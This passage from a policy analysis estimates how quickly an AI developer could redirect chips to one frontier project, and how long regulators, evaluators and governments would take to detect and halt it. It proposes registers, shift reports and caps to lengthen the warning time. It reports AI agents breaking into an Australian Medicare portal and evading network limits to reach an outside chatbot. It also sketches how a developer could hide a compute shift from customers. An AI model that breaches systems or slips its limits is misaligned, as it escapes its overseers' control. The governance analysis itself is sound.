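| New data center | Permit offices, utilities, chip suppliers, satellite analysts | 4–24 months |
| Rental from another company | The two companies, then investors | About a month for a first large block |
| Government order | Cloud companies, then the customers they drop | 2–8 weeks if companies cooperate |
| Conversion within one company | Managers and the staff who assign chips | Hours to a few weeks |

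### Does the fastest route give the least warning?

The fastest route gives overseers the least advance notice, but a large conversion would be hard to hide once it began. OpenAI's customers would notice slower answers, lower limits or closed accounts if the company diverted four fifths of its inference capacity. If Google took back the chips it rents to Anthropic, Anthropic would know within minutes.

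After Anthropic's outages in early 2026, though, customers would probably mistake worse service at any developer for another chip shortage at first.

A patient developer could avoid even that. Suppose its fleet is growing fourfold a year and it uses half of it for research. If it sends every new chip to research, its R&D compute grows 1.8-fold in three months, compared with 1.4-fold if research keeps its usual half. Customers would lose nothing and would notice only that usage limits had stopped rising.

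Overseers might also have some warning time after the chips have moved, because a larger training run would probably take at least three months. But a company could start benefiting within days if it used the extra chips to run more copies of an existing model as researchers.

### Reporting laws and embedded evaluators

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's *Section 1422 Reporting*, published by the New York State Senate, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. The limit is 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

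The provision most relevant to a mobilization requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. A careful company might mention a mobilization in this summary. But the provision doesn't require it to report how it divides its chips, and a project that began the day after one summary would be three months old by the next. The summaries are confidential, although the state may share them with other agencies.

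California's law is similar. It also provides for confidential summaries of risk from internal use, according to the text published by CounselStack. California allows 15 days for ordinary incident reports, compared with New York's 72 hours, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. California also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, which could matter when only insiders can see a conversion. The protection mainly covers staff who work on safety risks, so an engineer who schedules computing jobs might not qualify. Illinois has also passed such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

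The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to report compute itself. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The rule can reveal a large run before it finishes. However, every leading developer routinely passes that threshold, so crossing it would not set a mobilized project apart. Ten million H100e running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 21 minutes.

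Government offices also need people to read the reports. Gov. Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's new AI oversight office in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

Evaluators inside the companies are better placed to notice a conversion. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

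An evaluator who shares an office with researchers would probably hear within days that most of the company's chips had moved to one project, but might not be able to tell a government quickly. These arrangements exist to assess risk and publish findings, and a requested delay of a few weeks could use up most of the warning time. Google, which could convert more compute than anyone else, is not part of either arrangement.

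### How long news took to reach Canberra

News can travel slowly from an AI company to a government, as an unusually precise record of one 2026 incident shows. On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

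OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on September 10. The message went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email, about three months after the breach happened.

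OpenAI took 54 of those 92 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay. The government accounted for the other nine days, which is still a long time if a company can convert its chips in one day.

The comparison with a mobilization isn't exact, because a company wouldn't need to search old records to discover a project its own managers had ordered. The first 54 days therefore wouldn't apply, but the other 38 would still be longer than the month in which Google might put a quarter of the world's compute on one effort.

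Stopping a model can be much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and that output stops if the system fails.

Most of the delay usually comes before the stop. On September 20, 2026, another OpenAI agent got around its network limits and reached an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A faster switch shortens only the time after someone decides to use it. OpenAI also decides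 when to use this switch, so a government that wanted a halt would first have to persuade or compel the company.

### Breakout time

Nuclear experts measure this kind of problem by a country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated Iran's at two to three months before the 2015 nuclear agreement and at about a year under it.

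The agreement gained most of that time by reducing Iran's equipment and material. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also agreed to keep at most 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, about 98% less than before. Inspectors got better access too, under a procedure that limited disputes over suspicious sites to 24 days. A 24-day dispute would have taken up at least a quarter of the old breakout time, but only 7% of the new one.

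The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment. In July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks, so even the 24-day procedure would have been too slow.

A similar measure for compute would be the time an actor needs, after deciding to act, to direct a quarter of the world's operating compute. Google might need a few weeks. A developer that rents its chips would need many months unless a government helped. The actor would then still have to train a model or run enough research to gain a decisive lead, just as a state with enough uranium still has to build a weapon.

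Inspectors would find it harder to tell what chips are being used for than what uranium is being enriched for. Iran's power reactor needed only low-enriched fuel, so weapons-grade uranium would have been strong evidence of a weapons program. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether it ranks advertisements or trains a model that would decide the race, so overseers would spend more of their time working out what they had seen.

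### A time budget for overseers

Overseers have to complete four steps before the mobilization has its decisive effect:

Response time = detection + confirmation + decision + action

The table gives delays for the four steps, taken from real cases and rules. Detection here starts when the company knows what it is doing and ends when it tells the government.

| Step | Quick response | Slow response | Basis |
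|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 days | 29 days | New York's limit for incidents; OpenAI's wait before emailing Australia |
| Confirmation | 5 days | 9 days | Time for Services Australia to confirm the weakness; time for the news to reach the prime minister's office |
| Decision | 14 days | 56 days | Range for the United States in a clear emergency |
| Action | Under a minute | 14 days | OpenAI's halt system; time to answer a top-priority government order |
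| Total | About 3 weeks | About 3½ months | |

Even the quick response would often come too late to stop a company from converting its chips, but it would come well before a three-month training run finished. With the slow response, a company that converted its chips within a week could train its first larger model before anyone intervened. If the company built a new data center instead, even the slow response would usually come in time, provided somebody recognized what the data center was for.

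Both totals are rough, and the quick one is optimistic. It assumes that New York's 72-hour limit for safety incidents would also apply to shifts of compute, and that the company would obey immediately. The decision takes more than half the time in both columns, so better detection alone would save less than half the total. Officials could save more by agreeing in advance on what would count as a mobilization and who could order a pause.

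If the government itself were mobilizing, confidential reports would go to the people running the project, or to officials who answer to them. Congress, the courts and foreign governments would have to rely on budget requests, leaks and complaints from displaced customers.

### Ways to lengthen the warning

Some companies say they want more monitoring. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government measures to "facilitate monitoring and coordination" as AI advances and promises concrete proposals for pacing development. Researchers and legislators have already proposed several specific ideas.

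#### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register would record who owns each large batch of AI chips and where it is. Officials could start with the sales records of the few companies that design nearly all of the chips. At the current rate of growth, a register of new sales alone would cover about 60% of the world's compute within a year, so officials wouldn't need to trace every old chip. The register would miss smuggled chips, and China would be unlikely to open Huawei's records to foreigners. If the register leaked, thieves and saboteurs could use it to locate chips.

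Location checks would make such a register harder to cheat. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds comes from a chip at most about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, would require some form of location verification for advanced chips that American companies export. Nvidia has opposed building hidden controls into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators questioned the company in 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20, so location checks could also reduce its sales.

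Both proposals would help against smuggling and secret stockpiles, but they would not detect a conversion, because the chips keep the same owner and stay in the same place.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are processing, and that inspectors compare a sample of these snapshots with the developer's account of its training. This could expose an undeclared training run without inspectors reading all of the developer's data, but it would need hardware that developers couldn't tamper with. It would also be less useful against a company that ran existing models as researchers, since inspectors could mistake that for ordinary use by customers.

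#### Reports of large shifts in compute

The most direct remedy for conversion is a duty to report it. A rule could require a developer to notify a regulator within 72 hours if its R&D compute rose by more than, say, a quarter in a month. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a similar reporting rule, which covered any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting rule would have revealed large clusters, but not a change in how a company used them.

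A rule based on hourly use would set off constant alarms when developers switch chips between serving customers and training every day, as Anthropic does at Project Rainier. A monthly average would prevent most of these alarms but could hide a sudden conversion for weeks. A weekly average seems a reasonable compromise. Ordinary growth could also look like mobilization, because a developer whose compute quadruples in a year adds about 40% every three months.

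Even a good rule would produce false alarms. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports a year and one describes a real mobilization. If its staff recognize 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 10% of the others, they will raise about five false alarms for every real one. That may be tolerable if they follow up each alarm with a phone call, but issuing an emergency order each time would be dangerous.

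Cloud companies could check the reports of developers that rent their chips. Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these providers could keep records of their customers' computing and help regulators verify them. That would work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent chips, but not for Google, Meta and SpaceX, which own their data centers and would be reporting on themselves.

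Companies would object, with some reason, that the figures reveal their strategy, since a rival could learn when a big training run had started. Reports would therefore have to stay confidential. Confidentiality would also avoid the extra risks that developers take in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when they have information about their rivals.

#### Caps on compute

An agreed cap would follow the Iranian example by making the actor's starting share smaller. Suppose the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year, and an actor that can capture half of all new chips wants a quarter of the total. It would need a little over two months if it started from 20%, about four from 15%, and about six from 10%. With a cap of 15%, even the slow response would just about arrive in time.

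The cap would have to limit how many chips an actor could quickly direct. A promise by Google to use only 15% of the world's compute for frontier AI would do little, because Google could break it overnight with chips it already owned. The 2015 agreement dealt with the same problem by moving surplus centrifuges into storage under inspectors' watch. Few companies would agree to store working AI chips, which lose value quickly and could otherwise earn billions of dollars. Google could instead sell some chips or commit them to other users under contracts it could not easily escape.

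Antitrust law would make it risky for companies to agree on caps among themselves, so a government would have to approve the agreement or impose the cap. American officials might well refuse, because a cap of 15% would restrict several American companies in the coming years while China, still below the cap, would be free to grow.
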